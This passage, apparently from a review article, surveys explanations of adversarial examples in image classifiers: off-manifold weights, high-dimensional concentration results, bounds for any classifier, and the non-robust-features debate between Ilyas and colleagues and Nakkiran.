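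The estimate of the manifold is also coarse. The autoencoder's reconstructions of CIFAR-10 images were on average 7.88 away from the originals, while the unrestricted perturbations were about 0.3 long. The mean squared error reported for the autoencoder implies a distance nearer 0.55, which is still longer than the perturbations. The appearance of the on-manifold changes is more persuasive. They opened the loops of an 8 to make a 2, and turned the ground under an aeroplane blue when the target was "ship", which changes confined to a random slice of pixel space would not do.

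### Weights that training never touches

Melamed and colleagues proved that training can leave a network vulnerable off the manifold, in a case simple enough to follow step by step. Their network has one hidden layer of m units and computes

N(x) = Σ uᵢ · max(0, wᵢ·x),

where the sign of N(x) gives the label. Each uᵢ is fixed at 1/√m or −1/√m, and training changes only the weights wᵢ. All the training images lie in a flat subspace through the origin, which leaves ℓ perpendicular directions in which no image varies.

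For a training image x, the gradient of the network's error with respect to wᵢ is a multiple of x. Each training step therefore changes wᵢ by a weighted sum of training images. Since those images all lie in the subspace, so does the change, and the part of wᵢ perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random initial value throughout training.

These leftover values have no effect on any image in the subspace, because their product with such an image is zero. They can change the score once an attacker moves the image out of the subspace. With standard starting weights, which are random with variance 1/d, the slope of the score in the perpendicular directions is at least √(kℓ/2md) with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16), where k is the number of units active for the image. If half the units are active and nine tenths of the directions are unused, the slope is at least 0.47. A step with an ℓ2 length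 of about 2 would then change the score by 1, if the slope held that far. For comparison, an all-white CIFAR-10 image has a length of 55.

A steep slope does not guarantee that the boundary is near, so Melamed and colleagues also proved that a perpendicular perturbation can change the label. The same direction works for every image in the subspace, with the sign reversed for the other class. This second theorem requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1)log(m²d), which allows at most eight hidden units for images the size of CIFAR-10's. The theorem on the slope does not need this condition, which the researchers regard as a limitation of their proof technique.

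If leftover weights are the cause, shrinking them should help, either by starting with smaller weights or by using regularisation. Dividing the standard initial weights by √(2d), about 78 for CIFAR-10, limits the perpendicular slope to 1/√d, so a successful perturbation would have to be about as long as the image itself. Regularisation multiplies the leftover weights by (1 − ηλ) at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the penalty. They keep shrinking because no training image increases them.

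Ordinary regularisation may be too weak to shrink the leftover weights enough. With a learning rate of η = 0.01 and a regularisation strength of λ = 0.0001, plain gradient descent would take about 690,000 steps to halve them and 4.4 million to reach the same limit on the slope.

Melamed and colleagues tested smaller starting weights in the first layer of a three-layer network, using MNIST digits projected onto a 32-dimensional subspace. The smaller weights increased the distance to the decision boundary for attacks perpendicular to the subspace and for unrestricted attacks, but had almost no effect on the distance for attacks within the subspace. This is unusually good evidence for a subject that relies heavily on correlations, because the researchers changed the proposed cause and saw an effect only where the theory predicted one.

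It is unclear how far the result extends to photographs. Real images vary a little in nearly every direction, so training alters the corresponding weights, and the researchers leave curved manifolds as an open problem. In the theorem, the steep perpendicular slope is left over from before training, whereas in the dimpled manifold model, training creates it. Both can be right, because the square in the dimpled model lies halfway up the cube. Every training point then has the same non-zero height, so training can change the weights on height.

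### Why people might not notice

The data-manifold view also suggests why people barely register adversarial perturbations. People, like networks, learned to see from natural images, and a perturbation perpendicular to the manifold brings a picture of a panda no closer to any picture of a gibbon. If people name the natural scene that a picture most resembles, they should still say "panda".

People can see some changes that move an image off the manifold of natural images. Anyone would notice a grid of bright green dots over a photograph, for example, and that change is well off the manifold. A change can also stay on the manifold and be invisible. Shamir and colleagues' on-manifold perturbations of ImageNet pictures were nearly six times as long as the unrestricted ones, but still too small to make a noticeable difference.

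Even the weaker claim, that people keep giving the changed image the same name, needs a further premise. If a network responds arbitrarily to unnatural images because it lacks experience of them, people should too, since they have no more experience of them. The premise must be either that human vision responds weakly to changes in these directions, or that it treats an unfamiliar picture as a version of the nearest familiar one. A nearest-neighbour classifier does the second by design, but the geometry of the data gives no reason to expect people to do so.

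### Adversarial examples on the manifold

*On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues, 2026) still lists the off-manifold account among the existing theories. The main objection to the account is that adversarial examples also exist on the manifold, where training does constrain the network.

Finding adversarial examples on the manifold requires knowing where the manifold is, so Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, built a dataset whose manifold they knew. It consists of the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, each shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated by random amounts. A decoder turns a short list of numbers into each picture, so changing the numbers moves the picture along the manifold. The on-manifold attack searches for a change of at most 0.3 in each number that makes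 the network misclassify the picture while the letter stays the same. For handwritten characters, clothing and faces, the researchers trained a separate generative network for each class to serve as the decoder.

The attack found adversarial examples on every dataset, though with much more difficulty than an ordinary attack. Many of the changes were meaningful, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover.

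Stutz and his co-authors then trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images. With more data, both test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell. The success rate of ordinary attacks stayed roughly the same whatever the test error, and it remained near 100% against fully connected networks. The researchers concluded that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, meaning mistakes on images that could have appeared in a test set. On this reading, the objection concerns a different problem that more data can reduce.

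The distinction is convincing for the letters and handwritten characters. It is weaker for the clothing, where the generated images were further from real mistakes, and for the faces, where most of the on-manifold examples were not very realistic. The on-manifold attack also limits how much the decoder's input changes, not how much the pixels change. Rotating a letter slightly can change its pixels by far more than the usual perturbation budget allows, so these examples do not show that small perturbations stay on the manifold.

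Stutz and colleagues also report that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold almost at right angles, and that the nearest point on it is nearly always the original image. They reason that if a well-trained network's error is close to zero all along the manifold, the error can rise quickly only in perpendicular directions. But the letters vary in only six ways in a space of 784 dimensions, so a random perturbation would also have more than 99% of its length off the manifold. The experiment with different amounts of training data is better evidence that the two problems are separate.

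Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained networks to distinguish two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. The surface of such a sphere has only one dimension fewer than the space around it, so the data left almost no directions unused. The networks still had adversarial examples on the spheres themselves. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell reply that the spheres had too few training points, and that on densely sampled circles adversarial examples exist even when a network classifies the whole manifold correctly. A network can therefore be vulnerable without many unused directions, or without making mistakes on the manifold. With photographs, both problems probably occur, since nobody could sample a 20-dimensional manifold of images as densely as 1,000 points cover a circle.

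## Whether high dimension makes adversarial examples inevitable

Gilmer and colleagues suspected that in a space with enough dimensions, even a tiny error rate puts a mistake close to almost every input, whatever the network's design. They built their two spheres to test this idea, which is broader than the data-manifold view. Other researchers soon proved related results for any classifier. But each proof assumes something about how the inputs are distributed, and photographs do not seem to meet those assumptions.

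### Errors on a sphere

The inner sphere had a radius of 1 and the outer one 1.3, both in 500 dimensions. The researchers trained a network on 50 million random points, and it then classified 20 million new ones without a mistake. But an attack that moved points along the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of only 0.18 from the starting points. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. When the spheres had fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

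The reason is concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to any set of substantial volume. The squares of a point's 500 coordinates on the inner sphere add up to 1, so a single coordinate is typically about 1/√500, or 0.045. Almost the whole surface therefore lies near the equator, whichever direction we choose as north. Suppose a network misclassifies 1% of the sphere, and all its errors lie in one cap around the north pole. To cover 1% of the surface, the cap must extend down to a height of about 2.33/√500, or 0.10, above the equator, so the average point is about 0.10 away from it.

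For a given area, errors are farthest away on average when they form a cap. This follows from an isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about which shapes have the least space close around them. If a network errs on one point in ten million, the average distance to an error can be at most about 0.23. Gilmer and colleagues trained networks of three designs, the largest with 29 million parameters, and the average distance was always close to the maximum for the network's error rate.

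The theorem does not apply to a network that makes no errors, and such a network is possible for this task. The researchers also tried a simpler network whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid. With unlimited training data, it learned a boundary that fits between the spheres everywhere. With a million examples, it again made no mistakes on 20 million test points, but well over half of the ellipsoid's 500 axes had the wrong length. At a random point, the axes that are too long and those that are too short average out, but an attacker can move the point along the axes that are wrong.

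*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that gives a near-perfect robust classifier for the spheres from a modest amount of data. Concentration of measure helps the classifier because it makes two random points on a high-dimensional sphere of radius r almost exactly r√2 apart. If the method links every pair of points within a distance slightly greater than √2, all the points on the inner sphere are linked and those on the outer sphere stay isolated.

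Gilmer and colleagues doubted that their limit carries over to real images. For handwritten digits, they constructed a set of errors that covers 1% of the images but is an average of 6.59 away from the images. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the distance was only 1.3. The construction works because digits, unlike points on a sphere, vary much more in some directions than in others, so the errors can all go at the far end of the direction with the most variation.

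### A bound for any classifier

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a result that covers even classifiers that make no mistakes. The classifier may divide the cube of possible images among the labels in any way. Take a class whose label covers no more than half of the cube, and draw an image from that class at random. The probability that the classifier either gets the image wrong or changes its answer within an ℓ2 distance of ε is at least

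1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε).

U is the highest density that the class reaches anywhere in the cube, compared with an even spread. It equals 1 if the class is spread evenly over all possible images, static included. (The published theorem has 2π in the exponent, a misprint that Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, corrected from the proof.)

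The proof starts from the part of the cube that has other labels, which is at least half of the cube. An isoperimetric inequality shows that nearly every point in the cube lies within ε of any set that large. Only the points further away are safe, and their total volume is at most exp(−πε²)/(2πε). Since the density of the class never exceeds U, the probability that a point drawn from the class is safe is at most U times that volume.

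Nearly every point in the cube is close to a region that fills half of it. For example, a plane can divide the cube into images with an average pixel value above 0.5 and images with an average below it. An image's distance to that plane is the deviation of its pixel sum from n/2, divided by √n. The sum of n random pixel values has a standard deviation of √(n/12), so the typical distance is √(1/12), or 0.29, in any number of dimensions. The typical distance between two random images, however, grows in proportion to √n.

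With U = 1 and ε = 1, the bound is 99.3%. A perturbation of length 1 spread evenly over 150,528 colour values changes each by 1/388 of its range, or about 0.7 of a grey level in an 8-bit file. According to *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a 2024 forum post, two ImageNet pictures with that many values are typically about 130 apart.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the change is spread evenly. If a classifier's answer depends only on whether one colour value is above 0.5, an attacker may have to change that value by nearly half its range. That is a large change in the ℓ∞ norm, and the theorem is much weaker for that norm. At the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the formula gives a negative number even for U = 1, so it guarantees nothing.

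The assumption about U matters more. With ε = 1, the guarantee disappears once U exceeds about 145. If the same eight colour values are below 0.5 in every image of a class, the class fits into 1/256 of the cube, so U is at least 256 and the guarantee no longer applies. A larger ε helps little. For ε = 10 in 150,528 dimensions, the guarantee still fails if every colour value in a class is confined to 99.7% of its range. Real photographs are far more restricted than that because their neighbouring pixels are closely related.

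Shafahi and colleagues acknowledged this and gave an example in which dimension by itself makes no difference. Like Tanay and Griffin, they enlarged handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels. A classifier for the large digits can average each block and pass the result to a classifier for the small ones. Averaging shrinks a perturbation of ℓ2 length bε to at most ε, so the best possible classifier for the large digits tolerates perturbations at least b times as long. The images are also b times as long, so the tolerated perturbation stays the same relative to the length of the image.

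Ordinary training did not produce such classifiers, and networks trained on larger digits were much easier to fool. After adversarial training, however, the perturbations needed to fool the networks grew with digit size roughly as the argument predicts. Networks for CIFAR-10 were far more vulnerable than networks for digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels, although the images have almost the same number of dimensions (3,072 and 3,136). The researchers attributed the difference to the complexity of the images, and called the question in their title "ill-posed" because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the measure of distance.

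### What the theorems count as an adversarial example

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extended the argument about spheres to every space with concentration of measure. In such a space, more than 99% of points lie within some small distance b of any set that fills at least half the space. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1% of the space. If more than half of the space were further than b from every error, more than 99% of the space would lie within b of that region. This would have to include some of the errors, which is a contradiction. At least half of the space is therefore within b of an error, and nearly all of it is within a slightly greater distance. The paper left open whether the space of natural images is concentrated in this way.

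*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes instead that a smooth generator makes each picture from a list of d random numbers drawn from a bell curve. Suppose that when the list changes, the picture never moves more than L times as far as the list does. If no label covers more than half of the pictures, more than 80% of them lie within 2L of another generated picture with a different label. If the pictures are scaled to a typical length of about √d and L is 1, this distance is a fifth of that length for d = 100 and a fiftieth for d = 10,000.

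These results use different definitions of an adversarial example, and the definition decides whether a perfect classifier can have any.

| Result | What the attacker must find nearby | Assumption about the inputs | Covers a perfect classifier? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gilmer and colleagues | An input that the classifier gets wrong | Spread evenly over a sphere | No |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | An input that the classifier gets wrong | Any concentrated space | No |
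| Shafahi and colleagues | A label other than the original's true class | Density in the cube of at most U | Yes |
| Fawzi and colleagues | A label other than the one the original received | A smooth generator with random inputs | Yes |

In the last two rows, the new label may be correct. If the task is to tell bright images from dark ones, a perfect classifier must change its label when an image crosses the dividing line, and most images in the cube are very close to that line. Under the theorem's definition, nearly all of them would have adversarial examples, although the classifier never makes a mistake. The claim that adversarial examples are "inevitable even for a perfect classifier" is therefore weaker than it sounds. The difference between a changed label and a wrong one hardly matters for a photograph of a panda, because no tiny change turns a panda into a gibbon.

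*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) makes an assumption about the network rather than the images. It uses an isoperimetric inequality for rotations to prove that convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples at any fixed depth. Because the proof assumes random weights, it does not show that a trained network must have adversarial examples.

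### Ordinary errors seen up close

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) avoided assumptions about natural images by studying noisy copies of a single photograph. They made each copy by adding a random number, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, to each pixel value, so the distribution of the copies is known exactly.

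If the decision boundary is flat, the share of noisy copies that a network misclassifies determines the boundary's distance from the original image. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary affects whether a copy crosses it, and that part is a single random number with standard deviation σ. If 1% of the copies cross, the boundary is 2.33σ away, or 0.23 when σ = 0.1. A typical noisy copy in n dimensions is about σ√n from the original, or 5.54 in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, so the boundary is about 24 times nearer. In three dimensions, a typical copy would be only 0.17 away, closer than the boundary.

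To test whether real networks behave this way, the researchers found the noise level at which each test image had a 1% error rate, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, the distance was close to what a flat boundary would give. One ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. With a flat boundary, that rate implies a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. An attack that accepted any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024, so an estimate based on one kind of error in noise can be much larger than the distance to the nearest error.

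Ford and colleagues could apply a theorem to the noisy copies themselves. If any network misclassifies 1% of the copies, at least half of the copies lie within 2.33σ of an error, and a flat boundary is the best case. The five networks they tested were already close to this limit. Noisy images can therefore become much safer from attack only if the network makes fewer mistakes on them, which is hard to achieve. A network trained on CIFAR-10 images with noise of σ = 0.15 classified 99.9% of its training images correctly, but only 77.5% of new images with the same noise.

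On this account, adversarial examples are ordinary errors, and an attacker finds the nearest one. This helps explain why they lie so close to the original image. It also gives a practical test of a defence, which is whether it reduces errors on noisy images. Several published defences that had turned out not to work also failed this test. But the theorem does not cover the original photograph, which is not a typical noisy copy. One adversarially trained network for handwritten digits resisted small perturbations without doing any better on noisy images, because its decision boundary was far from flat. The account also does not explain the errors on noisy images, where people make far fewer.

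### Classes that fill almost no volume

The theorem about the cube does not apply when a class occupies a small enough part of it. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, proved that robust classification is possible only in such cases. If a classifier resists nearly all perturbations up to length ε, at least one class must have nearly all its images in a set whose volume shrinks exponentially as dimension grows. Goradel and colleagues call such a class localised, a term that avoids confusion with concentration of measure.

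An image is safe only if it lies more than ε from the edge of the region that the classifier assigns to its label. In high dimensions, very little of the region's volume is that far from the edge. For example, removing the outer 1% of the radius of a ball in 3,072 dimensions leaves less than one part in 25 trillion of its volume.

Concentrating each class in a small volume does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could share the same small region. Pal and colleagues proved that one does exist if the classes lie in sets more than 2ε apart. It gives each label to every point within ε of that label's set. In one of their examples, one class lies in a small cap on a sphere and the other is spread over the rest. The first class's density has no upper limit near the pole, which makes the bound of Shafahi and colleagues uninformative. The distance of this class's points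 from the pole is uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.1, so a step of 0.01 can move at most a tenth of the class out of the cap.

This does not contradict the earlier theorems, because it breaks their assumptions. It also does not provide a way to find a robust classifier for photographs. Pal and colleagues cite human vision as evidence that one exists, since they consider it very good, though imperfect, at resisting small perturbations. If they are right, at least some classes of natural images must be localised.

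### The same pictures at higher resolution

Earlier attempts to measure concentration in real data mostly used small images such as MNIST and CIFAR-10. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) covers some of them. Goradel and colleagues shrank larger pictures to several sizes to vary the number of dimensions while keeping the subject the same. They used photographs of vegetable seeds (VegSeed), photographs of food (Food-30), and AI-generated pictures, which the network had to match to the program that made them (ResynthDB).

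To estimate how much of the cube a class fills, they drew the smallest box around its images, with sides along the directions in which the images vary, and calculated λ = −ln(volume)/n. A box with every side e^(−λ) long would have the same volume. For VegSeed, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 by 96, equivalent to sides of 0.45 and 0.05. In the 27,648 dimensions of the larger images, such a box fills about one part in 10^35,000 of the cube.

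The rise may be partly an artefact. Estimating the box requires more images than there are dimensions, and VegSeed has only 300 photographs per class, so the researchers made about 100 altered copies of each. This gave roughly ten images per dimension at the smallest image size but barely more than one at the largest. With so few images, the box looks too thin in some directions. But even at the smallest size, where λ = 0.80, the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover changes as small as those in real attacks. It applies only when the mean squared change to a pixel value is above roughly 0.25. Two random points in the cube differ by only about 0.17 on that measure, and the attacks on real networks needed between about 0.000001 and 0.0001.

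Goradel and colleagues then attacked 192 networks: four designs, each with ordinary training or one of three defences, on three datasets at 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. For each network, they reported the mean squared error (MSE) at which the attack succeeded on 90% of the images the network had classified correctly. The MSE fell as resolution rose. For the most robust networks, it dropped between 64 and 400 pixels by a factor of about 6 on Food-30 and more than 20 on ResynthDB.

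An average over pixels can fall simply because there are more pixels. Multiplying the MSE by the number of colour values and taking the square root gives the total ℓ2 length, which is the distance that the theorems use:

| Pictures and network | Fall in MSE, 64 to 400 pixels | ℓ2 length at 64 | At 128 | At 256 | At 400 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Food-30, ResNet-50 | 7.8 times | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
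| Food-30, ResNet-50 with adversarial training | 5.6 times | 1.97 | 2.71 | 4.12 | 5.22 |
| ResynthDB, EfficientNet | 8.4 times | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| ResynthDB, ResNet-50 | 132 times | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| ResynthDB, ResNet-50 with adversarial training | 235 times | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.32 |

Total perturbation length shows the opposite trend on Food-30. All 16 combinations of network design and defence took a longer perturbation to fool at 400 pixels than at 64. On ResynthDB, the length rose for eight combinations, fell for seven and stayed the same for one. Higher resolution therefore did not generally bring the decision boundary closer in pixel space.

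However, the pictures, as vectors, also become longer as resolution rises. If resolution made no difference, as with the enlarged digits, the length of the perturbation needed to fool a network would have grown by a factor of 6.25 between 64 and 400 pixels. On Food-30 it grew by a factor of only 1.2 to 2.8, so the networks did become easier to fool relative to the length of the picture.

Geometry does not seem to force that extra weakness. A classifier for large pictures could average them down to 64 pixels a side and use the small network, and averaging never increases the MSE of a perturbation. Such a classifier should be about as robust per pixel as the small network, though losing fine detail would probably make it less accurate. The networks trained on large pictures did not learn anything so robust. One of the four designs shrinks or enlarges every picture to 224 pixels a side before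 classifying it, and its MSE also fell as resolution rose. Its number of input dimensions stayed the same, but the attacker had more values to adjust at higher resolutions.

Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the main cause of adversarial examples is the combination of high-dimensional geometry with the data, or the design of the networks. They proved that, under assumptions like those of Shafahi and colleagues, an attacker in high dimensions who chooses which wrong label the network gives needs only a slightly larger change than one who accepts any wrong label. If every label covers at least a thousandth of the cube of possible images, the additional ℓ2 length is about 1.5, regardless of dimension. In their experiments, targeted attacks needed larger changes than untargeted ones, but the gap in mean squared error narrowed as resolution increased.

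### A theorem about any classifier includes people

These theorems measure a perturbation by its length, which is a poor guide to visibility, and they don't distinguish networks from other ways of assigning labels. They therefore bear on the claim that the border is near, but not on whether people barely register the move across it.

Fawzi and colleagues recognised that people pose a difficulty for their argument, because a person who names pictures is also a classifier. If a smooth generator with many random inputs described natural images, small perturbations would have to change people's answers too, on any task that uses those images. If people resist these perturbations, natural images cannot come from such a generator, and the theorem does not apply to them. In both cases, the number of dimensions cannot explain why a network labels a picture a gibbon when a person sees a panda, since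 both are given the same picture.

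## Predictive patterns that people cannot see

If a person and a network name different objects in the same picture, they must be relying on different things in it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that networks rely partly on patterns that predict an image's class but people do not perceive. The overall brightness of the striped images was one such pattern.

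On this view, the weakness arises because an ordinary classifier is trained only to be accurate. It uses any signal that helps and gives no special status to features such as tails or ears. This version is the closest of the five to the wording of the geometric hypothesis, because Ilyas and colleagues trace the weakness to a mismatch between the human idea of a small change and "the inherent geometry of the data".

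### Useful but fragile

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a score for how furry the picture looks. They scale each feature so that its average over the data is 0 and its mean square is 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, so f tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero even after an attacker changes every image, within the budget, to make y·f(x) as low as possible. A useful feature that fails this second test is called non-robust.

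Ilyas explained this more plainly in *Malevolent Machine Learning*, an article in Communications of the ACM. A floppy ear still indicates a dog after small changes to its pixels. A very faint pattern might indicate the class just as reliably, but an attacker can easily hide it or replace it with that of another class.

### Learning from labels that look wrong

If adversarial perturbations contain real evidence for the wrong class, a network should be able to learn from that evidence alone. Ilyas and colleagues tested this in four steps.

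1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image, they chose a target class and used PGD to find a perturbation, with an ℓ2 length of at most 0.5, that made the network give the target label.
3. They relabelled the altered image with the target class, so that a picture of a dog might carry the label "frog".
4. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

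In one version of the experiment, the researchers picked the target class at random, so the visible content of a picture gave no information about its label. A new network trained on these pictures classified 63.3% of the test images correctly, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data and 10% for guessing.

In the other version, the target was always the next class on the list, so every dog was labelled "frog". This is a harder test because the new network could fit its training images by learning to call anything that looks like a dog a frog, and it would then get every test image wrong. It still classified 43.7% of test images correctly. On a simplified ImageNet with nine broad classes, such as dogs and insects, accuracy was 87.9% with random targets and 64.4% with fixed ones.

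A control experiment supports this reading. When the researchers made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network, the new network got only 5.8% of the test images right in the fixed version. It gave 65.5% of them the next label on the list, so it had learned the visible rule. With perturbations from the ordinary network, it gave only 16.2% the next label, so the invisible patterns had more influence than the visible ones in that case.

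These results are hard to reconcile with Tanay and Griffin's claim that the boundary tilts because of overfitting. If the perturbations had exploited only chance patterns in the training images, training on them would not have helped the networks classify new photographs. The networks also scored 55% with random targets and 44% with fixed targets on CIFAR-10.1, a test set that other researchers collected later.

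### Removing the fragile patterns

The other experiment tried to remove non-robust features from the data. Nobody can delete such features directly, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to filter them out. For each training image, they took a different image at random and adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same outputs in the network's last hidden layer as the training image did. They then gave the adjusted image the training image's label. Whatever remained of the starting image had no connection with that label, so a new network could learn only from patterns that the adversarially trained network used.

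They then trained new networks on the rebuilt images in the ordinary way. As a control, they also rebuilt the images with an ordinary network as the filter.

| Training images | Training method | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
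| Rebuilt with a resistant network | Ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Rebuilt with an ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0% |

Changing only the training data raised robust accuracy at the smaller perturbation budget from about 4% to 48%. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) uses this result to argue against any theory that attributes adversarial vulnerability to one ingredient of training, such as the learning algorithm or the network's design, regardless of the data. The networks trained on the rebuilt images had all the same ingredients but were much harder to fool.

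They were still far from robust. Under attack at a budget of 0.5, they misclassified more than three quarters of the test images. The result also depends on details of training. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. Robust accuracy at the same budget was about 19% when the training images were randomly flipped and cropped as usual, close to the original figure, but only 8% when they were not. The training data clearly affect robustness, but removing fragile patterns from them produced much less robustness than adversarial training does.

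### Two geometries in one example

Ilyas and colleagues also built a mathematical model in which the mismatch between the two geometries can be expressed exactly. Each of the two classes is a cloud of points that follows a bell curve in every direction. The clouds are centred at μ and −μ and have the same shape, described by a covariance matrix Σ. The most accurate classifier computes sign(xᵀΣ⁻¹μ). If the coordinates vary independently, this rule weights each one by its class mean divided by its variance. A coordinate that differs only slightly between the classes therefore gets a large weight if it hardly varies within each class.

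To illustrate the model with numbers that do not come from the paper, suppose there are two coordinates, with class means of ±(1, 0.2) and variances of 1 and 0.01. The weights are 1/1 = 1 and 0.2/0.01 = 20, so the best classifier uses the sign of x₁ + 20x₂. At the centre of the positive class, this score is 5, and its standard deviation is √(1 + 400 × 0.01) = √5. The threshold is therefore 5/√5, or 2.24, standard deviations away, and the classifier misclassifies about 1.3% of cases. But the boundary is only 5/√401, or 0.25, from each mean.

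A classifier that used only x₁ would have its boundary at a distance of 1, four times as far away, and would misclassify about 16% of cases. The second coordinate predicts better but is more fragile. On the scale that Ilyas and colleagues use, its usefulness is 0.89, compared with 0.71 for the first. An attacker with a budget of 0.25 can reduce these figures to −0.22 and 0.53, respectively.

The two geometries are two ways of measuring the same step. The attacker's limit is set in ℓ2 length, which stands in for human judgement. The classifier in effect uses the Mahalanobis distance, which divides the change in each coordinate by that coordinate's standard deviation. By this measure, a step of 0.25 is 2.5 units long along x₂ but only 0.25 units long along x₁. So a perturbation can be short for the person and long for the classifier, as the hypothesis requires. Ilyas and colleagues proved that,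 for a given total variance, an attacker who is penalized for length does the least damage when the classes vary equally in every direction. In that case the two measures differ only in scale.

Adversarial training blends the two geometries. Where ordinary training learns a variance s, training against an ℓ2 attacker learns

s/2 + 1/λ + √(s/λ + s²/4),

where λ falls as the budget grows. The proof covers only small budgets and a slightly relaxed version of the problem. If the formula holds for a budget of 0.25, the variances of 1 and 0.01 become about 1.16 and 0.115, and the relative weight on x₂ falls from 20 to about 2.

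| Classifier | Error | Distance from each mean to the boundary | Error under attack, ℓ2 budget 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ + 20x₂ (most accurate) | 1.3% | 0.25 | 50% |
| x₁ + 2x₂ (adversarial training) | 8.5% | 0.63 | 20% |
| x₁ alone | 16% | 1.00 | 23% |

The adversarially trained classifier still uses the fragile coordinate, because ignoring it altogether would cost accuracy even under attack.

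The best boundary here is tilted, like Tanay and Griffin's, but for a different reason. Their nearest-centroid classifier would misclassify about 15% of cases here. The most accurate boundary tilts about 76 degrees away from that classifier's boundary, along the direction in which each class varies least. The tilt does not come from overfitting, because it reduces the error from 15% to 1.3% on both old and new data.

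Robustness does not always reduce accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues give another example, like the striped images, in which one boundary is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but ordinary training produces a fragile one. The model assumes that people overlook x₂, by using the ℓ2 norm to measure how large a change looks to them, but does not explain why they overlook it.

### Perturbations that teach nothing

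In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper, with the team's replies. In the sharpest objection, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built adversarial examples that seem to contain no useful features.

If aeroplanes usually appear against blue sky, a PGD attack targeting the label "aeroplane" may make a dog picture slightly bluer, and that blueness is real evidence for the class. To avoid this, Nakkiran trained ten more networks of the same design from different random starting weights. He then searched for changes that made the target network give the wrong label while the other ten still gave the right one. These perturbations fooled the target network 99.3% of the time. They gave a newly trained network the same wrong label only 1.7% of the time, compared with 82.5% for ordinary PGD.

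Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with fixed targets, using an ℓ2 budget of 2.5, five times the original, and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Perturbations in the training images | Test images given the correct label | Test images given the next label on the list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 | 2.8% | 70.8% |
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ | 2.5% | 75.9% |

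The new networks learned nothing useful from his perturbations and relied on the visible content of the pictures instead. He concluded that adversarial examples of both kinds are common, and that the kind a researcher finds depends on the search method.

Nakkiran also described a dataset with no fragile direction. Every image is almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with a little noise in the pixels, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule gives the same answer after any change of up to 0.9 per pixel, on a scale from −1 for black to 1 for white. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of them, including those with wrong labels. A change of 0.01 per pixel could then reverse its answer on almost every test image. The network had been robust after a single pass through the data, before it memorised the wrong labels.

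Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never meant to deny that bugs can cause adversarial examples. They meant that fixing the bugs would not be enough, because useful features would still leave networks open to attack. They added that networks also learned nothing from perturbations that do not transfer, as one would expect if shared non-robust features make attacks transfer.

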